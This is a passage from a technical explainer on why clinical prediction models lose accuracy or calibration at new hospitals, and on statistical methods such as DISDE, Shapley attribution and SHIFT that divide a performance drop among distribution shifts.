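The overall calibration error at a hospital is the average of ξ(x) over its patients. If the model is perfectly calibrated at the source, ξ(x) is 0 for every type of patient seen there. A different mix of patients at the target changes the weights on these zeros, but their average is still 0. This requires overlap, because ξ(x) is unknown for types of patient the source never had. The AUROC can still change with the mix, since it depends on how widely the risks are spread. In the earlier example, it fell from 0.74 to 0.62 even though every predicted risk was correct.

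In diagnosis, the outcome often causes the inputs, as when pneumonia causes fever. A case-mix change is then a pure prevalence shift, with p(x|y) unchanged. For any threshold τ,

sensitivity = P(f(x) > τ | y = 1)

specificity = P(f(x) ≤ τ | y = 0)

Analysts calculate sensitivity only among people with the disease and specificity only among people without it, so the ratio of sick to healthy patients affects neither. The AUROC summarises the two over all thresholds and therefore stays the same too. But calibration changes. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of disease are multiplied by the same factor, the new prevalence odds divided by the old. A well-calibrated model should therefore show an unchanged AUROC, a calibration slope of 1, and an intercept of

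logit(new prevalence) − logit(old prevalence)

In the sepsis example, where prevalence doubled from 10% to 20%, the intercept would be 0.81, but the AUROC of raised lactate as a test for sepsis would stay at 0.85.

Van Amsterdam illustrates both cases with simulated patients in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. For the diagnostic model, the disease affects 20%, 33% and 50% of patients, and raises the average of a single measurement by one standard deviation. This gives an AUROC of 0.76 in all three places. But when the model trained on screening patients predicts a 20% risk for a hospital patient, the true risk is 50%. For the prognostic model, he varies the distribution of risk and keeps the link between input and outcome fixed. The model stays calibrated in all three places, but his parameters imply AUROCs of about 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61.

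He also checked the theory against a published collection of cardiovascular models, with 1,170 validations of 342 models. For each validation, he calculated the relative change in the AUROC's distance above 0.5. The variance of this change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the collection included only 16 validations of 11 diagnostic models, and prognostic studies may vary more for other reasons, such as different lengths of follow-up. The collection had no usable calibration data, so the half of the theory about calibration remains untested there.

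The theory can rule out some explanations. EuroSCORE II relies largely on facts known before surgery. If it was well calibrated for the patients used to build it, a different mix of its recorded risk factors cannot fully explain why it overestimated deaths among Dutch patients.

Van Amsterdam also concludes that there is better evidence of a model's robustness when its AUROC holds but its calibration changes, or the reverse, than when both hold. If both hold, he argues, the test settings did not differ in any meaningful way. The first claim is a useful warning against easy tests, but the second is too strong. In the sepsis example of covariate shift, raised lactate became twice as common, yet calibration stayed the same and the AUROC moved only from 0.850 to 0.846. Van Amsterdam also notes that one can construct cases where the AUROC stays constant under a covariate shift.

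Many models use both causes and effects of a disease as predictors. A diagnostic model might use age, which affects the risk of pneumonia, and temperature, which pneumonia raises. If a hospital starts to see older patients but pneumonia is as common as before at each age, the risk for a given age and temperature is unchanged, so calibration holds, though the AUROC may change. If an epidemic makes pneumonia more common at every age, calibration fails. Knowing that a model is diagnostic therefore isn't enough to predict which pattern will appear.

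An unrecorded common cause can change both measures. In van Amsterdam's example, a model predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers, and smoking causes both. Suppose 40% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers have yellow fingers, and 10% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers develop lung cancer. If 20% of people smoke, someone with yellow fingers has a 7% risk of cancer. If 50% smoke, the risk is 9%, because a larger share of the people with yellow fingers are smokers. The proportion of cancer patients with yellow fingers also rises, from 30% to 37%, so neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) is stable.

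Real hospitals also tend to differ in more than the cause. A specialist centre may see more cases of a disease and also more advanced cases, which are easier to recognise, so both calibration and the AUROC change. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. The tidy patterns therefore describe what would happen if only the case mix had changed, and a departure from them suggests that something else changed.

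### A stable ranking with the wrong risks

A seemingly clear performance pattern can have many explanations, as a recent radiotherapy validation study shows. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a model to predict radiation pneumonitis, a lung inflammation that can follow radiotherapy for lung cancer. They built the model on 580 patients from one Chinese centre and tested it, without refitting, on 100 from another. Its inputs include age, cancer stage, smoking, two blood markers and the radiation dose to the lungs.

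The AUROC was 0.708 at the first centre and 0.718 at the second. The calibration slope was 1.133, but the intercept was −1.043, so the odds of pneumonitis were about a third of what the model predicted. Chen and colleagues describe this as a difference in baseline risk and suggest that adjusting the intercept may be enough.

The pattern resembles a prevalence shift, but the intercept of −1.043 is too low for a change in prevalence alone to explain. Pneumonitis occurred in 31% of patients at the first centre and 25% at the second. A pure prevalence shift between those rates would give an intercept of about −0.28. To produce −1.043, the model must have predicted an average risk of more than 40% at the second centre. It predicted higher average risk for these patients than for the original ones, although a smaller proportion of them developed pneumonitis.

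The second centre's patients may have had some protection that the model does not include, such as better lung function or better supportive care. Or its doctors may have been slower to record mild pneumonitis, even though both centres used the same grading scale. The inputs may also differ in meaning. The model uses V30, the percentage of the lung that receives at least 30 gray of radiation. Any tissue that receives 30 gray has also received 20, so V30 cannot exceed V20 for the same lungs. Yet the published summary of the second centre's patients gives an average V30 of 19.7% and an average V20 of 16.8%. This may be only a misprint, but if the data contain the same error, the model's inputs overstated the dose, and an acquisition shift would account for some of the excess predicted risk.

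Chance is unlikely to explain the intercept, which is roughly four standard errors from 0, but it could more easily explain the apparent stability of the ranking. Only 25 patients at the second centre had pneumonitis, and the confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.576 to 0.831. The data are compatible with a large fall in discrimination, so the pattern is less certain than the two similar AUROCs suggest.

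### Looking for the cause before recalibrating

A simple recalibration would correct the average predicted risk in all of these scenarios. Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that analysts should first ask why the risks are wrong. They call an adjustment reflexive if analysts make it in response to miscalibration without considering the cause. In one of their examples, the Framingham heart disease model, developed in a mostly white population, overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the original averages and incidence with those of each new population, without discussing what had made the predictions wrong. Another team did the same after the model underestimated risk for Indigenous Australians.

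Two hypothetical hospitals, G and H, show how the same gap between predicted and reported cancer rates can have different causes. Both use a model that predicts whether a prostate biopsy will show aggressive cancer. At each, the average predicted risk is 30%, but pathologists report aggressive cancer in only 20% of biopsies. At G, the reports are accurate. More of its patients have had regular screening, which the model does not account for, so fewer of their cancers have become aggressive. At H, the pathologists grade the tissue too leniently and miss a third of the aggressive cancers.

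The calibration figures at G and H could be identical. Lowering the predicted risks would be right at G, where patients really have a lower risk. At H it would make the model reproduce the pathologists' mistakes, and some men with dangerous cancers might then never have a biopsy. H needs a second reading of its slides. Once the grading there improved, a recalibrated model would also underestimate the reported risk.

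Recalibration often helps before anyone has found the cause, which is the strongest reason to do it anyway. In 132 of their tests, Gulati and colleagues checked whether using each model could do more harm than treating everyone or no one, at treatment thresholds from half the outcome rate to twice that rate. Before recalibration, 91% of the tests showed harm somewhere in that range. Adjusting the intercept reduced this to 73%, and adjusting the slope as well reduced it to 53%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers adjusted and tested the models on the same patients, but the gain is large. A hospital that trusts its outcome labels could reasonably recalibrate now and investigate afterwards, but doing so could cause harm at a hospital that has not checked its labels, like H.

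### Testing what changed

Analysts with data from both sites can also test directly which distributions differ. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) start with a diagram of which variables cause which, then test whether each variable's distribution differs between source and target when its direct causes are held equal.

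Suppose the target has older patients and more cases of a skin condition common in old age. The researchers weight the patients so that the age distributions match, then compare the frequency of the condition again, repeating the comparison on many random resamples of the data. If the difference disappears, age explains it. If it remains, something else about the target affects the diagnosis, and the researchers add an arrow from the site to the condition in the diagram. When they compared random halves of the same data, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, though less consistently in small samples. It also detected shifts they had planted.

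The tests were applied to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The model was trained on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service and evaluated on 1,843 from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most about 1 percentage point in the American data, but by up to nearly 13 points in the Colombian data.

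Almost everything the researchers tested had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The images differed too, even between patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex. For one common growth in older women, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. The researchers found a similar combination of changes within a single Boston hospital, when they took a model that predicts long stays and moved it from general intensive-care units to cardiac ones.

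The tests are only as reliable as the diagram, which leaves out anything that one of the sites did not record. Schrouff and colleagues also simplified the tests by comparing averages and reducing each set of images to the output of a trained model. The tests could therefore miss some differences between two sites.

Their method needs labelled cases from the target. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance*, developed one for medical images that does not. It compares new images with a reference set using both the diagnostic model's outputs and general features of the images. An encoder, a neural network trained without any diagnoses, produces these features by condensing each image into a list of numbers.

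If either comparison finds a difference, the method estimates the prevalence of disease in the new images, resamples the reference set to match it, and compares the features again. If the features now agree, the method reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, the images have changed, and the method checks whether the adjustment removed a difference in the diagnostic model's outputs. If it did, the method reports both kinds of shift; otherwise it reports only a change in the images.

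Roschewitz and colleagues tested the shift-identification method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, resampling the data to create known types of shift. The method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of acquisition shifts with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. When prevalence and image characteristics changed together, it recognised the mixture 85% of the time with 1,000 images, though the average ranged from 75% to 100% across datasets and types of shift.

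These are good results for a method without labels, but there were only three possible answers and the right one was always among them. A hospital's shift may not be one of the three. If doctors began to diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, the X-rays could look the same as before, and the method would not detect the shift. It also puts a new scanner and a change in the ratio of men to women into the same category, covariate shift, although the two would need different investigations.

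### A change in the data need not explain the drop

A test can show that a distribution changed without showing that the change affected the model. When Roschewitz and colleagues altered the proportion of women in a set of chest X-rays, a test comparing the pneumonia model's outputs detected the shift less than 5% of the time, about as often as a false alarm. A test comparing general features from an encoder detected it every time with 1,000 images. The pneumonia model's outputs had hardly changed, so an investigator who blamed a fall in accuracy on the new mix of men and women would probably be wrong, despite the highly significant result from the feature test.

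Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients. In a dataset of hundreds of thousands, a difference of a few months in average age can be highly significant. Even a large change in the patient mix does not affect the overall error if the model does equally well on the groups involved. If the error is 10% both below and above the age of 65, doubling the share of older patients leaves the overall error at 10%.

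The reverse mistake is to rule out a variable as the cause because its distribution is stable. At hospital D, where new codes made the model worse on simple cases, a test of the case mix alone would have detected no change.

To estimate how much one change contributed to the drop, analysts need to estimate how the model would have performed if only that change had occurred. Schrouff and colleagues' tests show that age, diagnoses and images all changed, but not how much each contributed to the 13-point gap in Colombia. Any of them could account for most of the gap or almost none of it. Dividing a drop among several changes requires separate statistical methods, which have their own assumptions.

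## Statistical attribution: dividing a drop among possible shifts

Attribution methods estimate how many points of a performance drop are due to each shift. To do this, analysts work out how the model would have performed if only some parts of the data had changed. No real hospital has such data, so they construct a hypothetical one from the source and target hospitals' records.

### The two-way split

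Write Z0(x) for the model's average loss at the source among patients with inputs x, and Z1(x) for its average loss at the target among patients with the same inputs. E0 and E1 are averages over the source's and the target's patients. Then

E1[loss] − E0[loss] = (E1[Z0] − E0[Z0]) + E1[Z1 − Z0]

The term in brackets, the covariate-shift term, keeps the source's loss for each kind of patient and changes only how common each kind is. The other term, the outcome-shift term, keeps the target's mix of patients and changes the loss for each kind. The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts E1[Z0].

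In the pneumonia example, a hospital with C's patients and D's codes had an error of 23.75%, against 14% at A. Suppose x records only whether a case is simple or complex. A's error rates of 10% on simple cases and 30% on complex ones would give 20% in the new half-and-half mix, so the covariate-shift term is 6 points. The new codes add 7.5 points to the error on simple cases, which are half of the total, so the outcome-shift term is 3.75 points.

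This calculation changes the patients first, then the codes. If the analyst changes the codes first, while 80% of the cases are still simple, the codes add 6 points and the patients add the remaining 3.75. The two shares swap, although the hospitals and the total are the same.

### Comparing only the patients that both sites have

To calculate E1[Z0], analysts need the model's loss at the source for every kind of patient at the target. Suppose the target treats transplant recipients and hospital A, the source, never did. A's records contain no information about how often the model would have been wrong about such patients at A. Because of this failure of overlap, any value of Z0 for these patients would be a guess.

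Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this problem by comparing losses only on the kinds of patient that both sites have. Their method is called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of each kind of patient at the source and the target, the shared population has frequencies

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

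A kind of patient that is common at both sites gets a large weight, and one that is missing from either site gets none.

Suppose 80% of A's cases are simple and 20% are complex, while 40% of the target's are simple, 40% are complex and 20% are transplant recipients. The formula gives simple cases a weight of 0.8 × 0.4/1.2 = 0.27 and complex cases a weight of 0.2 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.13, so two-thirds of the shared population are simple cases. Suppose also that the model's error at the target is 13% on simple cases, 36% on complex cases and 50% on transplant recipients.

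| Patients | Simple | Complex | Transplant | Error at A's rates | Error at the target's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 20% | 0% | 14.0% | – |
| Shared | 67% | 33% | 0% | 16.7% | 20.7% |
| Target | 40% | 40% | 20% | unknown | 29.6% |

DISDE goes from 14.0% to 29.6% without using the unknown cell, and each step suggests a different repair:

- **More hard cases (+2.7 points).** The error rises from 14.0% to 16.7% because the shared population has more of the patients that the model already found difficult at A. Developers could retrain the model on A's existing records, giving these patients more weight.
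- **Changed outcomes (+4.0 points).** The error rises from 16.7% to 20.7% for the same mix of patients. Reweighting A's records cannot fix this. The developers need labelled cases from the target, or a new input that accounts for the difference.
- **Unfamiliar patients (+8.9 points).** The error rises from 20.7% to 29.6% because the target has patients who were rare or absent at A. The developers need to collect more cases like theirs.

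The boundary between the two patient-mix terms is rough, and Cai and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary. Without its transplant recipients, the target would have an error of 24.5%. It would still have a larger share of complex cases, a kind of patient well represented at A, and that larger share accounts for 3.8 of the 8.9 points.

Real records have too many inputs for analysts to list every kind of patient, so they train a membership model to tell source patients from target patients by their inputs. With equal numbers from each site, each patient's weight is the estimated probability of having come from the other site. This gives more weight to patients whose inputs are more typical of the other site.

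Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use American census data to predict whether someone has a job. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew the right answers. The table shows how many points of lost accuracy DISDE attributed to each term.

| Training data and target data | More hard cases | Changed outcomes | Unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the inputs | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
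| Only people aged 25 or under to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The standard errors were between 0.3 and 1.0 points, so the method clearly identified the right kind of shift each time. The repairs also raised accuracy in all three cases. In the first, a new West Virginia model that included education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the second, training on people of all ages raised it from 66% to 73%. In the third, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%, even though the largest term was the one that indicates a need for new data. The sizes of the terms are therefore only a rough guide to which repair will work.

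The division also depends on what the analyst uses as x. In another test, Cai and colleagues used features that neural networks had extracted from satellite images. With an ordinary network, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, and almost all of the drop was attributed to the change in features. With a network trained to produce similar features for the old and new images, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those points were in the changed-outcomes term. A hospital that harmonises its scans with another's could run into the same problem, because patients whose features look the same at both sites may not have the same risk.

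### When one shift looks like two

Suppose the model predicts disease whenever a single test is positive. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The disease affects 10% of patients at the source hospital and 30% at the target hospital, and nothing else differs.

At the source, the model misclassifies 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11% of patients. At the target, it misclassifies 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. The 2-point rise comes entirely from the shift in prevalence.

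To apply the two-way split, an analyst takes x to be the test result.

| Test result | Share of source patients | Error at source | Share of target patients | Error at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17% | 52.9% | 31% | 22.6% |
| Negative | 83% | 2.4% | 69% | 8.7% |

With the target's mix of results and the source's error rates, the model would be wrong about 0.31 × 52.9% + 0.69 × 2.4% = 18.1% of patients. The split therefore gives +7.1 points for covariate shift and −5.1 points for outcome shift. Someone who took these numbers literally would conclude that a large harmful change in the patients had coincided with a helpful change in what a test result means. They might then spend weeks looking for a better laboratory or treatment to explain the 5.1 points, when neither exists.

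Changing the order of the split gives quite different numbers, with +0.1 points for outcome shift and +1.9 for covariate shift. DISDE gives +2.8 for more hard cases, −2.0 for changed outcomes and +1.2 for unfamiliar patients. All of these sets are calculated correctly and add up to 2 points.

All three calculations treat p(x) and p(y|x) as parts that can change separately, but a prevalence shift changes both at once. Cai and colleagues point out that DISDE also works with y in place of x. At both hospitals, the error is 20% among people with the disease and 10% among people without it, so this version attributes the full 2-point drop to the change in prevalence and none of it to a change in p(x|y).

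An analyst who has the labels can and should run both versions. In real data, every term is usually nonzero in both, so the choice between them depends on what the analyst knows about the disease and the test.

### Shapley values and the causal graph

Zhang and colleagues build that knowledge into their method. They also address the problem of order by averaging over every order in which the shifts could enter. The method has four steps.

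1. The analyst draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, which gives that variable's distribution for each combination of its direct causes. If age affects blood pressure and both affect death, the factors are p(age), p(blood pressure | age) and p(death | age, blood pressure).
2. The analyst forms every possible hybrid of the two sites, taking some factors from the target and the rest from the source. Three factors give eight hybrids, including the two real sites.
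3. The analyst estimates the model's loss in each hybrid by reweighting the source's patients. To give A the target's half-and-half mix of simple and complex cases, for example, each simple case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each complex case a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With many variables, membership models supply the weights.
4. For each factor, the analyst calculates how much the loss changes when that factor switches from source to target, and averages this over all possible orders. The average is the factor's Shapley value.

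With two shifts there are only two orders. If v is the rise in loss that a hybrid shows over the source, then

share of the patients = ½ [v(patients) + v(patients and codes) − v(codes)]

At the hospital with C's patients and D's codes, this is ½ (6 + 9.75 − 6) = 4.875 points, and the codes get the same amount. In the earlier example of a line whose slope changed, moving the mean of x alone did no harm, but the method still attributes 0.5 of the 1.25 rise to the mean and 0.75 to the slope.

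The shares always add up to the total change. If the weights are exact, a factor gets a share of zero if it did not change or if its change never affects the loss. A factor that improved performance gets a share with the opposite sign. A share does not predict how much a repair would help. In the example, the codes have a share of 4.875 points, but a table that translated them back would lower the error from 23.75% to 20%, a gain of only 3.75 points. To find the value of a repair, a hospital can use the hybrid that includes every shift except that one, which analysts have already estimated in step 3.

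The method relies on strong assumptions. The analyst must know the graph, every variable in it must appear in the data, the factors must be able to change independently, and the target must contain no values that the source never had. More than a few factors also produce too many hybrids to compute easily (ten factors give 1,024), so analysts approximate the average.

Averaging over orders does not correct a wrong graph. In the prevalence example, a graph with an arrow from the disease to the test result attributes 2 points to prevalence and none to the test. Reversing the arrow attributes +4.5 points to the test results and −2.5 to the risk that goes with each result. Zhang and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which x causes y and only p(y|x) changes. The correct graph attributed nothing to p(x), while the reversed graph divided the change between both of that graph's factors.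 They argue that the second answer may still be meaningful but is less concise. That assessment seems too favorable if the reader will use the answer to choose a repair.

### An age shift in intensive care

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on the eICU data. They trained a model to predict death from vital signs, laboratory results and demographics at four hospitals in the American Midwest, then tested it at four in the South. Models usually lose little performance between these regions, so the researchers removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data to create a larger shift. They used only 250 Southern patients, as a hospital new to the model might have to. They based their causal graph on the one that Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara had estimated from the same database.

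The Brier score rose by 0.0366 from the Midwest to the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this rise, or 29.5%, to the change in the age distribution. The researchers then trained a new model after adding older Midwestern patients to the training data. They report that it performed 10.8% better in the South and that the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Adding these patients worked better than retraining on both regions' data together or on the 250 Southern patients alone.

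The study is good evidence that the method can detect a real age shift, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 29.5%, because nobody knows the true share. The two regions' patients may already have differed in age before the researchers removed anyone, and the rest of the shift was natural. The success of the retraining doesn't confirm the figure either, because the new model had more training data as well as older patients. Including those patients may also have changed its score in the Midwest, which is the baseline for measuring the gap. The percentages 10.8 and 36.6 repeat the digits of 0.0108 and 0.0366, so one pair may be an error.

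The other factors still accounted for about 70% of the rise. The researchers identify the distribution of vital signs for a given age and demographic group as a larger contributor than age was after the repair. Like the arrows in the earlier graph, this result does not show whether the patients or the measurements differed.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the performance drops of models that detect tumour tissue in microscope images from five hospitals. They attributed most of the drop to a shift in p(x), the distribution of images, and little to a shift in p(y|x), the distribution of labels given an image. They assumed that the image causes the label, since pathologists assign labels by looking at images. This is reasonable for the label, but an analyst interested in the tumour itself would assume that the tumour causes the image.

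### Variable by variable, without a full graph

Few hospitals could draw a reliable graph of 30 clinical variables. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that does not require one. The analyst only has to separate baseline variables, such as age and sex, from the other inputs. The method first divides the drop among changes in the baseline variables, changes in the other inputs for patients with the same baseline, and changes in the outcome for patients with the same inputs. It then looks for the individual variables behind the last two changes.

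To do so, it measures how well a shift in only a few variables reproduces the full pattern of losses across groups of patients. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points in younger patients and by 20 in older ones, and the two groups are the same size. A candidate shift that would lower accuracy by 9 and 18 points scores 1 − (1² + 2²)/(10² + 20²) = 0.99. One that would lower it by 2 and 4 points scores only 0.36. Shapley values then divide the scores among the variables.

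Singh and colleagues applied this method at a public hospital in San Francisco, to a model that predicts whether patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Its accuracy was 70% among patients in general but 53% among those with heart failure. Most of the fall came from covariate shift. The average of nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups, so listing the significant differences would have helped little. The method gave most of the weight to two of the 16 diagnosis codes, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which code mattered more.

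A variable can score highly for several reasons, and the method cannot show which one applies. For the covariate-shift part, Singh and colleagues list differences in how common a condition is, how often its record is missing, and how patients were selected. For the outcome-shift part, they list a real difference in the variable's effect, errors in measuring the variable, a new definition of the outcome, and a missing predictor. The method also cannot score the baseline variables, because it uses them to form the groups in which it compares losses.

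That last limit can affect which variables the analysis identifies. The researchers analysed a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and tested in Louisiana. Most of the fall in accuracy came from outcome shift, and annual income was by far the most important variable. But the method could not test age, sex and race, because they were baseline variables. When the group later analysed the same pair of states with a method that could test those three, it identified demographic variables instead. The data and models were not identical, but either result alone would have led a reader to suspect a different cause.

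### SHIFT: which patients, and which variables

Singh, Xia and colleagues designed the later method, SHIFT, to find groups of patients for whom a model has become much worse (*Who experiences large model decay and why?*, 2025). An average fall of 2 points, for example, could hide a fall of 15 points in a fifth of the patients.

The analyst first chooses two limits: ε, the smallest share of patients that counts as a subgroup, and τ, the smallest loss of performance that matters. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses, which are statements that the analyst accepts unless the data contradict them:

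- **Covariate shift:** for every subgroup A, E1[Z0 | A] − E0[Z0 | A] ≤ τ
- **Outcome shift:** for every subgroup A, E1[Z1 − Z0 | A] ≤ τ

These are the two terms of the two-way split, calculated within a subgroup. For instance, if the data contradict the outcome-shift hypothesis, then the model's performance has dropped by more than τ in at least one sizeable group of patients because the loss changed for patients with the same inputs.

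Anyone who searches thousands of subgroups will find one that looks bad by chance. SHIFT therefore splits each site's patients into two parts, using one to find the subgroup with the largest apparent decay and the other to test only that subgroup. It also corrects for the bias from estimating Z0, Z1 and the weights with machine-learning models.

Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients per site and changed the outcome only in a subgroup of about 8%, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests of whether distributions differ. Missing nearly half of such cases is a serious weakness for a safety check.

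### Testing the suspects

If the first stage finds a harmed subgroup, analysts construct a candidate shift for each variable or set of variables, in which only that variable or set drives the change. For a covariate shift, the variable has its target distribution, and the distribution of the other inputs given that variable stays as it was at the source. For an outcome shift, a patient's new risk can depend only on that variable and the patient's old risk, much as in recalibration with one extra input.

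The null hypothesis is now that the candidate variable explains the drop in every subgroup to within τ. SHIFT flags the variable if the test does not reject this hypothesis, meaning the p-value is above 0.05. This is the reverse of an ordinary significance test, where a small p-value marks the interesting result.

A flag therefore means only that the test has not ruled the variable out, which happens more often when the subgroup is small. Suppose accuracy in a subgroup has fallen by 15 points and τ, the limit on the unexplained drop, is 2 points. A shift in temperature would explain 3 points and leave 12 unexplained, which is 10 above the limit. With 300 patients and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test easily rules out temperature. With 30 patients, the standard error is about 7 points, so temperature stays flagged.

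Singh and colleagues prove that if one of the candidates matches the true shift, then with enough data SHIFT leaves it off the list no more than 5% of the time. The list can still include wrong candidates, and the researchers say the tests tend to flag more than necessary. For example, two variables that rise and fall together, such as two measures of kidney function, could both stay on the list. The true cause might also be missing from the candidates, because nobody recorded it or because the change does not have the assumed form. SHIFT might then flag nothing, or flag a variable that is only correlated with the cause.

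The tests do avoid the common mistake of flagging inputs whose changes do little harm to accuracy. In another simulation, two inputs changed, but only one of the changes affected the model's accuracy by more than the limit. Three standard methods flagged both inputs, while SHIFT flagged only the harmful one.

### Emergency visits at two hospitals

The most useful test of SHIFT used another 30-day readmission model, this one for patients with heart failure. Its developers trained it at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The comparison used 7,468 patients from the first hospital and 6,515 from the second. Accuracy was 6.1 points lower at the safety-net hospital, where 18.5% of patients were readmitted, compared with 12.4% at the academic hospital.

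With ε set at 5% and τ at 2 points, SHIFT found harmed subgroups for both kinds of shift. The covariate-shift subgroup contained 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients, and accuracy among them was 15.4 points lower. The number of emergency-department visits was the top variable for both kinds of shift and also the model's most important input.

Singh and colleagues reasoned that a variable flagged for both kinds of shift may have changed its definition, so they checked how each hospital's data had been prepared. They found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency department visits differently. After they corrected this, the test for harm from covariate shift was no longer significant. They also say that the original result is what one would expect from two such different populations. People who can't easily see a doctor use emergency departments for different reasons,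 so four visits at a safety-net hospital may not carry the same risk as four visits elsewhere.

Correcting the variable and rerunning the test provides much stronger evidence than the flag did, because the patients stayed the same and only the extraction changed. It is still not a full explanation, because a non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, and the reported correction concerns covariate shift, not the outcome shift that SHIFT also found. The double flag was a useful hint, but a change in prevalence can also produce it, and readmission was 50% more common at the safety-net hospital.

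An improvement after updating a model is weaker evidence of cause than an improvement after correcting a data feed. In the insurance example, Singh and colleagues updated the model only for the harmed subgroup, using only demographic variables. The AUROC in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after ordinary retraining for everyone. The targeted update may well be the better choice, though the confidence intervals overlap. But demographic variables could improve the model simply because they are associated with whatever differs between the states, such as the rules on who qualifies for public insurance.

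### Scanners or annotators

Attributing a performance drop is harder with medical images, because each one contains millions of values and an expert often has to draw the correct answer by hand. In December 2025, *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* extended the Shapley method to models that outline the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, and seven annotators drew the outlines. The causal graph has one factor for acquisition, which produces the image, and another for annotation, which turns the image into an outline.

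The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. In one experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's. In the other, they trained a model on data from three centres and tested it on data from the fourth.

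| What the researchers changed | Dice loss assigned to acquisition | Dice loss assigned to annotation |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 7.4% ± 8.9% |
| The centre | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 2.6% ± 5.8% |

On average, the method attributed more of the drop to the factor the researchers had meant to change. This was also true for a second measure, the F1 score. In the first experiment, the method attributed 12.8% to annotation and 5.8% to acquisition. In the second, it attributed 14.2% to acquisition and 8.4% to annotation.

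The spreads are larger than the averages for every Dice result, so the method could easily identify the wrong factor for a particular pair of annotators or centres. Another reason for caution is that the method gave 1.6% and 5.8% to acquisition when only the annotator was supposed to change. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have outlined different subsets of the patients, or changed their habits over time. Estimation error could also explain these figures, since the membership models that supply the weights were trained on very few patients. The researchers plan to check the method on artificial data where they know the true shares, and there is little reason to trust the exact percentages until someone does.

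In the second experiment, the "acquisition" factor can also include differences between patients. A new centre has different patients as well as a different scanner, and the graph has no separate factor for how advanced their disease is. If the fourth centre's patients had smaller lesions, which are harder to outline, the method would attribute the effect to acquisition. A hospital that responded by harmonising its scanners would then gain little.

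### What the methods need from the data

All of these methods need the true outcomes at the target, because Z1 is the loss there. The outcomes must also mean the same thing at both sites. Pathologists at hospital H missed aggressive prostate cancers, while at hospital G such cancers really were less common, but a two-way split would show the same outcome shift at both hospitals.

Overlap is a matter of degree. Suppose people on chemotherapy make up 2% of the source's patients and 40% of the target's. They occur at both sites, so the methods will run, but each one at the source gets a weight of 20. If the source has 500 patients, ten people account for 40% of the weighted average. If their error rate is 30%, sampling error among those ten alone gives the average a standard error of about 6 points, as large as many of the drops to be explained. Restricting the comparison to better-matched patients,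 as DISDE does, makes the estimate steadier, but analysts then learn little about people on chemotherapy. For SHIFT, Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients in the smallest subgroup of interest, so a hospital that wants to check groups of 5% needs about 2,000 patients.

The effect of an unmeasured difference ends up in one of the terms the analyst included, usually the outcome-shift term. This happened with education in the census example and would happen with immune status in the sepsis example. The analyst would see an outcome shift of the right size but have no measured variable to attribute it to.

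The methods also differ in how much structure they assume, though all assume some. Zhang's method needs the whole causal graph. The hierarchical decomposition and SHIFT instead need a list of candidate shifts, and SHIFT tests whether each candidate fits. The two-way split needs a causal assumption only when someone interprets its terms as two separate events. All of these methods work with average losses, such as error rates and Brier scores. They cannot directly explain a change in AUROC, the figure that most validation studies report, because AUROC compares pairs of patients instead of averaging a loss over individual patients.

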